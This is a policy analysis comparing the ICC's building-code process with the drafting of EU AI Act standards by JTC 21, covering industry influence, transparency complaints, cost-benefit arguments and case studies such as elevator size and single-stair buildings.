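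Industry also supplies much of the advice that officials receive. In its *2026 ICC Online Governmental Consensus Voting Resource* (2026), NAHB recommended a vote, with reasons, on each proposal it thought would significantly affect housing. The sprinkler trade association NFSA (2026) and the wood industry's AWC (2026) published their own guides. The ICC makes voters acknowledge that it does not endorse such guides and that voters need not follow them.

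An official who reads several guides will at least see some conflicting advice, since house builders and sprinkler companies want different things. Some advice also comes from other officials. For example, OBOA, a building officials' association, wrote the *2027 ICC I-Codes Voter Guide*, which covers proposals that matter to safety and enforcement. But future residents have no comparable organisation to write a guide on their behalf.

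NAHB calculates that it got the result it wanted on 85% of the proposals affecting house building in the 2027 cycle. This figure is hard to interpret as evidence of influence. It covers all stages of the process, so it does not separate NAHB's success in persuading officials from its success in persuading the committees, and some proposals would have failed without any lobbying. The results also did not necessarily harm the public. One of NAHB's successes was a change that lets builders reuse salvaged timber if a certified grader has checked it, which may well benefit everyone.

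NAHB's defeats are more informative, because they show that the process can produce rules that a rich, well-organised industry has fought from the first hearing to the last vote. Despite NAHB's opposition, the 2027 codes extend flood-resistant design to areas with a 1-in-500 chance of flooding in any year, require natural light in more rooms in apartment buildings, and apply the fire code to batteries in homes. Those rules might not have passed on a committee where house builders and their allies held enough seats to block a two-thirds majority.

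Officials also depend on the ICC to let them keep the final vote. In March 2021, its board took away their final vote on the energy code over the objections of local, state and federal officials (Boyce 2021, *ICC Eliminates Governmental Voting in Model Energy Code*). Under the current rules, the board's policy is to leave the final vote on the other codes with officials unless two-thirds of the voting members who respond agree to change this.

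### A possible electorate for AI standards

An AI standards body that copied this model would need officials with relevant experience and no stake in AI companies. Candidates include staff of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and of the market surveillance authorities that enforce the EU AI Act. American state regulators who oversee the use of AI in insurance, lending or employment could also take part.

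There are probably far fewer AI regulators than the 4,239 officials who could vote on the 2027 building codes, and most have had little time to learn from enforcement. Many have not yet inspected an AI system, whereas a building inspector may have visited hundreds of sites. A small electorate would also be easier to lobby, since a company could get to know most of the voters personally and might later offer some of them jobs.

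## The case for limiting companies' role in AI standards

Public officials cast the final vote on most of the ICC's codes. In JTC 21, which drafts standards for the EU AI Act, working groups of experts from companies, consultancies, universities and campaign groups write the text, and delegations from national standards bodies vote on it. European Commission officials may attend meetings and give advice, but they don't draft or vote.

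Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, argues that technology companies have far too much control over rules that will bind them. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, accepts that companies have technical expertise. It objects that they outnumber everyone else and that the public can't find out who they are. It wants the standards bodies to publish each expert's affiliation, the minutes and the working documents. It also wants consultants to name their clients, and it wants more seats for groups that represent the public.

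### Standards that decide questions of rights

Until the AI Act, harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The Act also relies on them to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Engineers can time how long a fire seal holds in a furnace, but they can't determine by testing how many more women than men a hiring system should be allowed to wrongly reject. The Act requires the risk that remains after a provider's precautions to be "acceptable", and the standard has to define what that means in practice.

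Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), who has worked on European standards for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023) had already warned in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. At a hearing recorded by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, ETUC adviser Guido De Jongh said that businesses had historically developed standards for their own needs and that participation fees keep non-commercial groups out.

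A committee can also avoid the hard question by prescribing a procedure. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, gives the example of a rule on representative data. The standard might list the steps a company must take to detect and correct bias, but a company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded that focusing on process makes outcomes harder to enforce. He also said that many participants prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements.

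The Act leaves such details to others, so it is reasonable to have a committee settle them. That is a weaker reason to fill the committee mostly with technical experts, because how much discrimination to tolerate is not mainly a technical question.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved. Conference biographies and similar pages supplied a few more. This produced 143 names:

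| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%, the figure that Euronews (2025) and others reported.

The list is incomplete. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list belonged to the committee, the search would have missed 57. Companies and consultancies would then have 39% of the members if none of the missing experts worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online. This is doubtful, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise a seat on JTC 21 than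 a civil servant does.

A later count appears to contradict the first. In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness surveyed members about their backgrounds. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

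The two counts may differ largely because they treated consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as industry. If the questionnaire let self-employed consultants call themselves independent, both counts could be roughly right, since 62% of the people on the group's own list did not work for corporations. Outsiders cannot check because the questionnaire results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, which requires a login. The Commission says it holds no official statistics.

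### What a head count leaves out

The largest technology companies had few people on the list. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. Together they had at least 11 of the 143 people, or about 8%. Huawei had another four. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. The figures therefore support the claim that business has a majority or close to it, but not the claim that the technology giants dominate. The second claim rests on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymous.

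The interviewees said a few well-paid people can have a large effect. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text. Shrishak pointed out that the closer the standard is to that policy, the cheaper it is for the company to comply. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees mentioned companies that place experts on several national committees. One participant in AI standards work described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager".

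Participant numbers are also a poor measure of effort. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents. But the few civil society experts in the working groups were very active and believed they had improved the protection of rights, so their 9% share may understate what they achieved.

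Nor does the list of experts show who votes. The national delegations do, and each takes a position agreed by a committee at home. Corporate Europe Observatory found industry majorities on the committees whose membership it could examine:

- In France, civil society had 4% of the members and researchers had 18%.
- In Britain, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit, two of the 89 members came from civil society.
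- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and branches of the electronics company Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. This gave them a prominent part in the discussions that produce national positions, though it didn't give Microsoft three votes, because a head of delegation must present the agreed national position. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November.

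### The dispute over an international standard

None of this shows that companies made a particular clause worse, as Carpenter and Moss's proposed test would require. A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard finished in 2023 for how an organisation manages its AI work, comes closer. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and JTC 21 had to write a standard for it. A participant in both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard.

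Other experts objected that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The Act also uses "risk" to mean risk to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the international standards use it to mean risk to the organisation. The standards' meaning would let a company weigh harm to people against its own opportunities and profit. A lender, for instance, might decide that the revenue from a scoring system outweighed the expected cost of complaints from people it had wrongly refused.

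JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The Commission made its own assessment and ruled 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act.

This case meets some of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. The Act's definition of risk gives a specific account of the public interest, and there is anonymous testimony that companies deliberately pressed for something else. But other experts resisted and the Commission agreed with them, so policy did not shift, and the case is better evidence of attempted capture than of actual capture.

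Similar attempts could succeed where nobody notices the problem. In JTC 21's published work plan, more than a third of the standards in development were highly or very highly similar to international ones. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for corporations. Similarity alone does not show that a text is weak, because copying an international standard is often a sensible way to spare companies from following two sets of rules. But nobody on the international committee had challenged its definition of risk until JTC 21 tried to use it for a law.

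### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles risk management. The Commission replied in August that it did not have them. The Commission officials who oversee the standards can use the standards bodies' internal platform, but it shows only which national body appointed an expert, not the expert's employer.

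By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint of 16 July 2025 accused the Commission of failing to make the process open and accountable. Its legal argument combined two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from a dispute over stone fill that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it, and that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked for copies of toy safety standards. The Court ruled that the public's interest in access to the law overrode the reasons for keeping the standards behind a paywall. Corporate Europe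 Observatory concluded that if the finished standard is law, the public is entitled to know how it was developed and who wrote it.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the European Commission 13 questions. One asked how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the process after the Court had told it to monitor the work in detail. The complaint had quoted such a disclaimer from the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). The Commission replied in February 2026 that it was not responsible for the technical content, but that the quotation left out its statement that it could review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them.

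The European Commission also said that it supervises JTC 21's work. Seven of its officials are registered there as observers and counsellors, five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They have no vote, but they explain the law to the experts and warn them when a draft departs from it. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on their progress, including how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

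In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against a checklist covering, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They found several problems, including requirements written at the wrong level of detail. The Commission will also do the final review itself. For earlier standards it relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry.

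The Commission conceded little on openness. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's ruling on access does not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argued that publishing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The commercial argument is reasonable for drafts, which contain much of the text that the standards bodies may later sell, but it is hard to see how it applies to a list of the drafters' employers.

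The Commission also rejected the group's proposal that standards bodies copy the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would bar anyone who works for an AI provider. But the standards bodies could adopt the disclosure rules without barring these employees. ANSI's disclosure rule has not kept company employees off American committees.

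The reply corrected one of the critics' points. Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted the standards bodies' code of conduct as committing participants to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others. The full sentence applies when participants use information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent, much like the usual rule for a private seminar. The non-profit expert who felt unable to discuss even who was on the committee may have read the rule too broadly, but a confusing rule can still keep participants quiet.

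In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work, but noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho was not satisfied and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

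In the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration, for three reasons. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, the standards would undergo a meaningful review of their substance before approval, and the Commission was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still stressed that openness matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The office titled its public notice *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

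The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had done its job, but the critics had identified a real gap. The finding concerns the Commission's administration, so it does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on European standards. According to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, the regulation would require standards bodies to publish a list of all stakeholders who help develop each standard. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

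### Lobbying over the code of practice

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the Act relies on a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Companies lobbied heavily over these models while legislators were negotiating the Act.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues had already studied how the industry influences American policy on such models. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), they interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned information management. These counts don't measure how often each kind of influence occurs. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The later work on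 JTC 21 also depends largely on interviews, but it is more specific because it names a committee, a document and a disputed definition.

Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the code, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Model developers had better access than most, because they attended dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory says other stakeholders were absent from these workshops. The chairs came from outside the companies and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and several other academics.

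The text did become narrower in one respect. The first draft, of November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final code, of July 2025, requires every signatory with a model in the most capable class to assess four specific kinds, which don't include discrimination or automated AI research. Developers must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more say over which ones to examine.

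Companies that wanted a shorter list got one, but the comparison doesn't show whether they caused the change. The chairs had hundreds of other comments to consider and may have thought the remaining four risks were the most urgent. Meta refused to sign the final code, so at least one large developer did not get the text it wanted.

The Ombudsman received a complaint about this code as well. *The Brussels Times* reported that an inquiry was examining possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on the reporting of energy use (*Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). In October 2026, Anjinho closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

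### Whether others can hold companies in check

The main reply to the critics is that societal groups already have ways to participate. EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in European standards work and public money to do it. They represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and all four follow JTC 21. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards (SBS) convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Anyone else can comment on a draft during a public enquiry before the vote.

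These are real positions, and a convenor can do much to shape a discussion. But the four organisations cannot vote, and they have little money. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields, about half the highest salaries Mueller and Yoo report for a new AI PhD. ANEC gets €1.37 million. The Commission accepts that these groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

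SBS is also an awkward example of a public-interest group because its members are businesses, and a small AI company may want cheap compliance as much as a large one does. SBS would probably object to a test that only Google could afford, but it is less likely to object to one that is too easy. *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), from SBS and two other business associations, calls for stronger representation of small firms.

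The Commission can refuse a standard, which is a stronger check, and it showed with 42001 that it was willing to reject a text large companies favoured. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

How well this works depends on whether reviewers can spot a standard's flaws. They can see when a definition of risk contradicts the Act, but a test that misses a particular kind of discrimination may look sound to anyone who has not built such a system. This is part of a wider problem, which is that companies know things outsiders do not. Timing also matters, because if the Commission rejects a finished standard shortly before the legal duties apply, companies have no standard to follow while the committee revises it. ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility and to set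 up a permanent, multidisciplinary team to assess standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission also argues that standards need "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", so keeping companies out would make the work slower and worse. The standards are already late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025, but by February 2026 it had cited none for the AI Act. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It was considering temporary guidance for companies but had no plans at that stage to write its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate.

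Nobody has shown that wider participation caused the delay. AI standards have to cover a new technology and a new kind of law at once, and European standards are generally slow. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the average standard takes six years, which the Commission hopes to cut to four. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping the Future* (2025) attributes part of this slowness to the time the Commission takes to cite finished standards.

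The best-documented delay on JTC 21 came from the fight over 42001, in which companies sided with those who wanted the international text. Some interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing the European work to keep decisions at the international level. They offered no direct proof, and a company that thought 42001 was good enough would have behaved the same way. Using 42001 unchanged would certainly have been quicker, but the Commission would have had to reject the result.

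Companies subject to the Act gained time, regardless of who caused the delay. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A provider that regards the duties as a burden has at least another 16 months without them for the first group of systems. It has little reason to hurry the committee, and if it has experts on JTC 21, it can slow the work by raising objections that the others must answer.

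## The case that strict standards raise costs and protect incumbents

Corporate Europe Observatory fears that companies will make AI standards too weak. Critics of American building codes say instead that the code process produces too many rules, because companies gain when a rule requires their product and because the public blames officials for accidents but not for high rents.

Two writers on housing policy, Jesse Zwick and Emily Hamilton, make this case in detail. Zwick, a graduate student at UCLA's Lewis Center whom UCLA Housing Voice's *Ep 99* (2025) introduces as a councilmember, studied how the ICC earns money, picks committees and counts votes. The study drew on published research, journalism and interviews with fire engineers, code consultants, city officials and housing advocates, according to *Shining a Light on the Black Box of Building Codes* (2026), a summary by California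 YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. The garage firestop example comes from *Reforming US Building Codes* (2024), which Hamilton, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, wrote for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*.

Neither measured how often the process produces a bad rule. They describe incentives and give examples, so their argument depends largely on whether the examples are sound.

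### Why officials might vote for too many rules

Friesen would leave the final vote to officials because they have no financial interest in the outcome. Zwick argues that they do have a career interest, since an official may lose a job over a fatal fire but not because apartments cost more to build. Few of the voting officials are engineers, and they have no budget to test proposed standards themselves. Some vote at the ICC for rules they know their own cities would reject, to "insulate themselves" from local pressure. They can then tell local builders that the requirement came from the national code.

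Hamilton adds that voters have little reason to study each proposal, because one vote among thousands will rarely change a result. Building inspectors also aren't responsible for housing supply or rents, unlike the elected officials who adopt the code.

The extra votes that small towns get may make this worse. California YIMBY reports Zwick's view that these votes tilt the code against cities' housing needs. This is presumably because a town with hardly any apartment buildings can vote for an expensive apartment rule that few of its residents will pay for.

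Zwick says that concrete suppliers have been able to stall mass timber, a structural material made from engineered wood, and that plumbers' unions have done the same to cheaper piping. These incumbents didn't need a new rule, because they only had to keep the code from permitting a rival product.

House builders' influence is a problem for the view that capture always makes codes stricter. Builders pay for most new requirements, yet they have reserved seats on the residential code committees, and NAHB got its way on 85% of the proposals it cared about in the latest cycle. Their influence may be strongest over the code for houses, while apartment buildings fall under a different code. That would fit Zwick's figure that mid-rise buildings cost 55% more per square foot than single-family homes, a gap that other rich countries don't have. But many things affect that gap, and the figure doesn't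 isolate the builders' influence.

The process has also been too lax at times. Disability campaigners tried for decades to get accessibility rules into the codes but failed, and Congress then passed the Americans with Disabilities Act.

### The missing cost-benefit test

The ICC requires a cost estimate with each proposal, but the estimate can contain very little detail. Hamilton quotes the ICC's sample answer for a rule adding a second exit door to certain rooms: $1,000 to $6,000 per door, "based on the cost of other doors historically used". The form doesn't require an estimate of how many rooms the rule would affect nationally or how much tenants would pay.

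Proponents don't have to state the value of the benefits either. They typically write that a change will "improve life safety" without estimating how many deaths or injuries it would prevent. If someone objects to the cost, supporters often reply that any life saved is worth it, and Hamilton says this argument often works.

Proponents of many code changes say the changes would cost nothing because they merely clarify an existing rule. One recent proposal would require elevators to have screens or video links so that deaf passengers can call for help. Its proponents described it as a clarification with no added cost when they submitted it to the ICC's code for new buildings, but said it would add as much as $5,000 per new elevator when they submitted it to the ICC's code for existing buildings.

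Hamilton wants the ICC to review old rules as well as new ones, wait at least six years between editions, and hire economists and technical experts to compare costs and benefits. Zwick would require a cost-benefit analysis of every amendment and let builders choose how to reach a required level of safety. They differ on who is most at fault. Hamilton would take the final vote away from officials and give it to a small group of informed stakeholders, as the ICC did with its energy code. Zwick calls the selection of the ICC's committees a "proverbial black box replete with industry influence", which is a reason to worry about who would be in Hamilton's small group.

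### An elevator rule with a cost of "none"

Zwick's best-known example is a rule about elevator size. American codes had required elevators in most mid-rise buildings to fit a stretcher 76 inches long. For the 2006 edition, a firefighter from Glendale, Arizona, proposed raising this to 84 inches, out of concern that a new sports arena's elevators would be too small for the local ambulance crews' stretchers. The rule also applied to apartment buildings with elevators, of which Glendale had very few. The firefighter listed the proposal's cost impact as "None". The proposal passed in a modified form.

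California YIMBY says that rules like this help explain why a basic four-stop elevator costs about $158,000 in New York and $36,000 in Switzerland. The comparison appears to come from Smith (2024), in *Elevators*, a report by the head of the Center for Building in North America, which campaigns for code reform. Smith's figures give the rule a much smaller part in the gap:

| Elevator | Capacity | Price |
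|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, adjusted for living costs and inflation | 535 kg | $35,348 |
| Brooklyn, if a European-sized car were legal (Smith's extrapolation) | 630 kg | $147,000 |
| Brooklyn, sized for a wheelchair to turn | 1,134 kg | $158,000 |
| Brooklyn, sized for a stretcher | 1,588 kg | $168,000 |

The $158,000 elevator is too small to meet the stretcher rule, so the rule doesn't explain why it costs more than the Swiss one. A manufacturer quoted $10,000 more for a stretcher-sized car in the same Brooklyn building. Even a European-sized car in that building would cost about four times the Swiss price. Smith attributes much of the remaining difference to scarce and expensive labour, a union that resists factory assembly, and technical standards that keep out parts made for the world market.

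The firefighter's change also accounts for only part of the $10,000, because the code already required room for a shorter stretcher. Florida never adopted the requirement for the longer stretcher, and one manufacturer sells a 2,500-pound elevator there and a 3,000-pound one in the rest of the country. At the Brooklyn rate of about $10 per pound, the 500 pounds of capacity added for the extra eight inches would cost around $5,000.

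A bigger elevator also takes up more floor space. Smith calculates that an American shaft occupies about 76 square feet per floor and a European one 41. In a six-storey building on land worth $150 per buildable square foot, the American shaft takes up $69,000 worth of space and the European one $37,000. The $32,000 difference includes room for wheelchairs to turn, so only part of it comes from making room for stretchers.

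The stated cost of "none" was therefore wrong, but the true cost might have been easy to justify. Suppose a regulator is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. At $10,000 per elevator, the stretcher requirement would be worthwhile if it saved one life per thousand elevators over their working lives. Lying flat matters most for people whose hearts have stopped, because they need continuous chest compressions. Smith notes that 7.7% of North Americans who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive to be discharged, compared with 11.7% of Europeans. The comparison gives no sign of a large benefit from North America's bigger elevators, but ambulance response times and many other differences could hide a small one.

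The example is weak evidence of capture by industry, since the proposal came from a firefighter with nothing to sell. The elevator industry urged changes to the wording. The example fits Zwick's account of officials much better, because a fire department would have to deal with a patient who didn't fit in the elevator, while somebody else would pay for the elevator.

### The second staircase

The two-staircase rule probably costs more than the stretcher rule, because the staircases and the corridor between them take up space on every floor. Smith compares typical American and European apartment floors of 5,825 square feet each. The European design leaves 90% of the floor as usable space and the American one 85%, a difference of about 290 square feet. At $150 per square foot, that is roughly $44,000 per floor, or $260,000 in a six-storey building, before counting the cost of building the stairs.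 The two designs differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to the rule's cost.

There is some evidence that a second staircase adds little safety. SmartBrief's *CodeWatch* reports that the Pew Charitable Trusts found single-stair buildings of up to six storeys to be at least as safe as those with two staircases, and that their residents had shorter exit routes. Pew's housing director says in Vital City's *The High Price of Fine Print* that "there's no trade-off with safety". The result may depend on other protections. A proposed Chicago ordinance would allow one staircase in buildings of up to six storeys only if they had sprinklers and self-closing doors, and the city's fire and buildings departments still oppose it as written. Zwick would expect their opposition, given their incentives, but the departments also know more than most people about evacuating burning buildings.

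The ICC has since relaxed the rule. Smith, Brody and Acorn (2026), in *E24-24*, proposed raising the limit for single-stair apartment buildings from three storeys to six. A joint working group of two ICC committees explains in *Floor Modification # 38* that it looked for a smaller increase that everyone involved could accept. At the hearing in April 2026, officials voted 86 to 34 for a limit of four storeys. The 2027 codes permit four storeys, according to the International Code Council's *Building Codes*.

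Zwick's complaint that the codes accumulate rules and never remove them is therefore too strong. Nearly 72% of the officials at the hearing voted to loosen a fire rule. But the working group was also watching states and cities that planned to change the rule without the ICC, so outside pressure probably helped.

### Whether stricter codes make homes dearer

Home builders and the International Code Council (ICC) differ sharply on whether newer building codes make houses more expensive. The National Association of Home Builders estimates that a decade of code changes adds about $40,288 to the cost of a typical new house (Fox Business, *Government regulations add nearly $132K to cost of new home, builders say*). The ICC cites a University of Alabama study of 45 cases in which a state adopted a newer residential code. House prices fell significantly after 32 of them, rose after two and showed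 no significant change after 11.

The ICC's account makes the codes look better than the evidence does. *Do Housing Prices Change with Building Codes?* reports in its abstract that prices fell more often than they rose, but that sample includes resales of homes up to ten years old. For newly built homes, which a new code affects directly, the overall effect was indistinguishable from zero. That result is still a problem for NAHB's argument. One possible explanation is that builders pay less for land when they expect higher construction costs, which would leave house prices about the same.

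The best estimate for apartments comes from a working paper by the economist Michael Eriksen and two co-authors, discussed in California YIMBY's *Cracking the Code on High Rents*. They priced a standard 30-unit, three-storey building under successive codes from 2012 to 2021, holding wages and materials prices constant. Most of the 130 significant revisions had no effect on cost. Sixteen raised it, by $393,645 in total, or 9.9%. If owners passed all of that on, the rent on a two-bedroom apartment would rise by $156 a month.

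Almost half of the increase came from one rule, which requires someone to watch for fires during construction. It costs $183,200 and does nothing for later residents, though it may protect workers and neighbours. The researchers didn't estimate the benefits of any of the rules. Their work shows that a few requirements can account for most of the cost, which is a good reason to examine the expensive ones before criticising codes in general.

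### Can a $150 rule kill people?

Zwick also cites an estimate that a code change adding $150 to the cost of building a house leads to between 2 and 60 early deaths a year. James Hammitt and colleagues published this estimate in 1999, when $150 was about 0.1% of that cost. They considered two ways a safety rule could do harm. Buyers would have less money for things that keep them healthy, such as food, medical care and heating, and builders would replace old, dangerous homes more slowly if new ones cost more.

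The first effect is tiny for any one family, so the total comes from adding up very small risks across many homes. Suppose builders finish a million homes a year and the rule adds $150 to each, or $150 million a year. Two deaths a year would be one for every $75 million spent, and 60 would be one for every $2.5 million. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether a rule that saves ten lives a year does more good than harm.

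The estimate also assumes that buyers bear the cost. If the Alabama researchers are right that new codes don't raise the price of new houses, landowners or builders bear it instead, and buyers have as much to spend on food as before. It also isn't safe to scale the estimate up. Applying it to NAHB's $40,288, and ignoring inflation, would imply between about 540 and 16,000 deaths a year.

The idea behind the estimate is sound, but the numbers are best treated as a reason to ask how many deaths a proposed rule would prevent, not as a count of deaths caused by building codes.

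### The same charge against AI companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of stirring up fear to get regulation that would favour it and hurt start-ups. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a Californian AI safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

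The exemption matters because a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a smaller company. A testing rule that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A law that exempts the smaller company doesn't impose this burden on it, at least until it outgrows the exemption. So Amodei's reply is a good answer for SB 53, but it doesn't show that other rules Anthropic might support would be equally harmless to small rivals, and it doesn't address motives. Exemptions also carry a risk, since a small developer might build a dangerous model.

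Dickinson makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on bad motives. A few large companies can gain a great deal by shaping a technology law, while the cost is spread over millions of people who have little reason to fight it. Legislators also have to guess how the technology will develop, and a wrong guess can lock in early designs. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws against fraud, negligence and breach of contract. A start-up can avoid committing fraud without a compliance department, and courts can apply these laws to AI as they have to earlier inventions.

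General law works best when the harm is modest and someone can prove who caused it. A lender that uses a faulty scoring system can compensate the people it wrongly refused. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore not be enough to prevent the accidents that worry AI safety researchers most.

A rule that favours large companies may still be worth having, as with drug trials. Lost competition is a drawback to count alongside the cost of compliance, but a testing requirement that drove out several small developers could be justified if it prevented a serious accident.

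The benefit is harder to estimate. Hamilton's economists could count deaths in apartment fires, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Its benefit exceeds its cost if it cuts the annual chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. The rule is worth ten times its cost if the cut is a full percentage point, but only a hundredth of its cost if the cut is 0.001 points. Economists can't use past accidents to determine which estimate is right.

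A cost-benefit requirement for AI standards could therefore favour whoever chooses the probability of harm. Companies that oppose a rule can document what compliance would cost them, while its supporters have to defend a guess. The analysis is more reliable for harms that already happen often, such as discrimination in hiring, and for compliance costs. A standards body could at least ask what a proposed test would cost a small developer, and check that estimate a few years after adopting the test.

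## Fire sprinklers in new homes: a safety rule promoted by its sellers

In September 2008 the ICC's voting members voted to require sprinklers in every new house and townhouse built under its residential code. Companies that make and install sprinklers had campaigned for the rule, and opponents said these companies had paid for many of the voters to attend. House builders, who would have to put the sprinklers in, fought the rule then and have fought it in the states since. House fires are common enough that there is some evidence on whether the rule was a good one.

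### The votes in Rochester, Minneapolis and Baltimore

A sprinkler rule for new houses came to a vote in Rochester, New York, in May 2007. The sprinkler trade association NFSA had been sending proposals to the model code bodies for more than 20 years. The rule needed two-thirds of the votes because a committee had rejected it, but it got only 56%. In NFSA's *International Code Council Sees Growing Support for Fire Sprinklers* (2007), its president called the result "a litmus test for what is to come". The association planned to spend the next 18 months building a coalition.

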